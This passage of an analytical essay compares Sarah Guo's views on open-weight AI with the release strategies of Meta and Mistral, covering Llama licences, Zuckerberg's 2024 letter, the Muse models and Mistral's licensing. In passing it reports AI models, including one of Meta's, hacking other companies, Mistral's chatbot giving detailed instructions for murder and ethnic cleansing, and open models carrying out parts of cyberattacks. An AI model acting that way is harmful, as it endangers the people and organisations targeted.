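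Hendrycks had just written a paper on national security with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that states can deter each other from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and that governments should keep AI that could help make weapons away from rogue actors. Anyone who accepts the second argument has a reason to oppose publishing such a model's weights, because rogue actors could download them.

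The show notes for Guo's interview with Hendrycks list topics, not questions, so they don't show whether she asked him the obvious question of how capable a model would have to be before he would keep its weights private. They also don't show what she conceded to him or left unanswered. That October, she and Gil included the interview among their "favorite conversations" of the year in No Priors' *The Best of 2025 (So Far) with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil* (2025).

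## How her position compares with Meta's and Mistral's releases

Two other guests on *No Priors* have had to decide whether to publish the weights of models their own companies paid to train. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, appeared in November 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, appeared in June 2026, in an episode that Castfox lists under a title about open-source biology. Both have argued for open models for years, and their companies now publish some models and sell access to others.

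### Llama and Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Meta launched its Llama family of language models for researchers only in February 2023 and allowed commercial use from that July. Outside developers downloaded the models and built on them. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) says that this gave Meta influence over the industry even while its rivals took more of the revenue.

Llama's licence was free for almost everyone but not strictly open source. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out had to ask Meta for permission to use it, and Meta could refuse. That rule affected a few of Meta's largest competitors but no startups. Meta also banned certain uses, including weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure, though it could not see how people used downloaded copies. Until mid-2024, it did not let developers use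 Llama's outputs to improve competing models.

In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of open release alongside a new Llama model, which Meta called the first open model to reach the frontier. Time traced his reasoning to Meta's long struggle with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its App Store revenue. If Llama became the industry standard, no other company could put Meta in that position again. Zuckerberg also pointed out that closed developers make money by selling access to their models, and suggested that this might explain some of their warnings about open ones.

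On safety, he treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He argued that open models cause fewer accidents because many outsiders can inspect and improve them. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to run far more copies than a criminal can, and can use those copies to stop the criminal. He measured harm against what people could already find with a search engine, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument.

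The point about computing power is plausible for some cyberattacks, since a bank with a thousand times as many chips as a hacker can search its own software much more thoroughly. It is weaker when a defence needs more than computing power. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, made this argument to Time in 2024 using the example of a virus, which Amodei also used two years later. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that some of the large actors are authoritarian states, and that countries with few resources would find it hardest to defend themselves. The search-engine baseline is also outdated. It suited models that mainly supplied information, but the best open models can now carry out long parts of a cyberattack themselves.

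Zuckerberg expected China to obtain closed models anyway, because most technology companies could not stop its spies from stealing the weights. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was to "just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg overlooks that a thief gets one copy, while published weights are available to every government and criminal group. But much of this exchange is now out of date because, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

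### What Meta publishes and withholds in 2026

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first model without open weights. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta also withheld the architecture and code but said it hoped to open later versions. Meta had already reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to standard tests. According to *Life After Llama*, the closed release worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

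In August, Meta returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with very few conditions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

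Meta introduced stronger models before it kept that promise. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it planned to open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it introduced models that customers use through an API, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, apparently the model it had promised in August.

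Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, 27 times as many as Glimmer, and stricter terms than the smaller model, which Meta gives away almost unconditionally. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions a licence with "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" pay nothing, so presumably some must pay. Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, and Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

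The security reason is a change from the 2024 letter. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and tested it against a company framework that sets thresholds for release. Meta has therefore accepted that some models may be too dangerous to publish. This brings it closer to Amodei, although he wants mandatory tests and Meta sets its own thresholds. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that Meta could control much more capable systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he cited at least three recent occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies.

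Meta also now sells access to its best models, which gives it a commercial reason to keep them closed that it didn't have in 2024. The cheapest tier of Muse Spark 1.2 cost 20 cents per million output tokens, but customers also had to share their data with Meta, according to The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts*. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that advertising revenue can subsidise such prices. By the reasoning in Zuckerberg's letter, Meta now has the conflict of interest that he saw in closed developers.

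Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next large open model eighteen months later. Zuckerberg's letter gave developers no right to an earlier release. Hedlin proposes a remedy that would rely less on one company's plans, in which the American government would promise in advance to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, partly because some open-weight developers report that investors are reluctant to fund a product that is given away.

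### Mistral's free and paid models

Mistral got its start partly because of Llama. In Gil's *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch recalled that he and his co-founders had seen developers building on the smallest Llama and thought they could make a much better model of that size. They took about four months, starting with no chips and training on roughly 500. Mistral released the model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, without Llama's limits on large companies or particular uses.

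In December 2023 Mistral released a second open model, Mixtral, and began selling closed ones. It added another closed model, Mistral Large, in February 2024. Mensch described this to Gil as an "open core" approach, in which free models attract developers and the company charges for stronger models and tools. Selling through Microsoft's cloud gained Mistral Large about 1,000 customers almost at once, because large companies find it easier to buy from a cloud provider they already use. The partnership also led critics to accuse Mistral of abandoning open source.

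By March 2025, Mistral was emphasising open release again, partly to compete with DeepSeek. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Mensch as saying the company was "as open as you can be", though it kept some trade secrets and did not publish its training data. It still earned money from closed models, a platform for business customers and chatbot subscriptions. Mensch said that open release helped him hire researchers, who want to contribute to their field, and that European customers wanted a supplier independent of geopolitical tensions. Being able to run a model on their own machines suits those customers particularly well.

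Mistral's current flagship, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion weights. The company presented it as open-weight on 6 October 2026, but according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon". Mistral released the weights on 29 October. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the licence is an adapted version of MIT, a permissive software licence, and the model is free unless the user sells hosting of it. The previous version used Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction. Mistral is thus more open than in early 2024, when it kept its flagship closed, but its terms are tighter than they were for the previous version. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, while KIberblick places it behind the best Chinese open models overall.

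### Mensch's interview with Guo and Gil

Mensch's episode of *No Priors* came out on 9 November 2023, a few weeks after Mistral 7B. According to the description of No Priors' *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch* (2023), he argued that open source "fuels the engine of innovation" and discussed why it could win against closed models. The timings show that Guo and Gil spent about seven minutes with him on the open-source ecosystem and then twelve on risk: two on proposed limits to computing power and scale, three on bioweapons, and almost seven on guardrails and safety. The show notes do not include Mensch's answers or the hosts' reactions, so they do not establish whether Guo endorsed or challenged his views on safety.

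Mensch told Gil in the separate interview that Mistral had spoken up during a movement against open-source AI in October 2023 because open release was the right way to make the technology secure and well evaluated. Mistral similarly claimed on its website that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws. 404 Media quoted this claim when it reported that Mistral's new chatbot gave detailed instructions on murder and ethnic cleansing. Outsiders had quickly found a flaw, as Mistral had said they could, but the company could no longer correct the copies people had downloaded.

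Mensch is also sceptical about the most extreme risks. Hogg (April 2024) reported in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* that Mensch did not believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and called other executives' fascination with it "very religious". Although he expected rapid progress and told Gil that office work would look very different within three years, someone who doubts that AI will ever outsmart people has less reason to decide in advance when to stop publishing weights.

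### Where their interests differ

| | Main reason for favouring open models | Source of income | Licence | Answer on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | They keep model sellers competing | Returns on startup investments | No known preference | None found |
| Meta | No rival should control what it builds on | Mostly advertising | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer; commercial conditions for Muse Spark Open | Outside scrutiny, defenders' computing power, company tests |
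| Mistral | Innovation, adoption by developers, European independence | Closed models, business platform, subscriptions | Apache 2.0 for Mistral 7B; Large 4 restricts sellers of hosting | Outsiders can audit open models |

Guo, Meta and Mistral would all lose if one or two closed labs could set prices for everyone else. But Guo benefits from having many suppliers, while Zuckerberg hoped in 2024 that Meta's models would become the standard. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who also supports open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

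An investor in applications can also tolerate one developer's change of mind more easily than a startup that depends on that developer can. Guo's forecast about open models proved wrong for Meta within a year, but it held for the market as a whole because Chinese developers and Mistral kept releasing them. A startup that had followed her advice to plan for several models could have replaced Llama with one of those models.

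Guo has invested in both Baseten and Mistral, whose interests conflict over the new licences. Baseten was among the companies offering Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so it could earn money from a model that Meta had paid to train. Mistral's licence for Large 4 restricts that kind of business, presumably to protect Mistral's own sales. Whether Guo would choose looser or tighter terms therefore can't be inferred from her investments.

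Guo does not appear to have asked developers to release training data as well as weights, and she has called DeepSeek's models open source even though they don't meet that standard. She also has a reason not to ask, because she is an investor in Mistral, which needs to keep something it can sell. She does not appear to have said how capable a model must be before its developer should withhold the weights, so it is impossible to tell whether she would want Meta to publish Muse Wonder or would accept Wang's reasons for keeping it closed.
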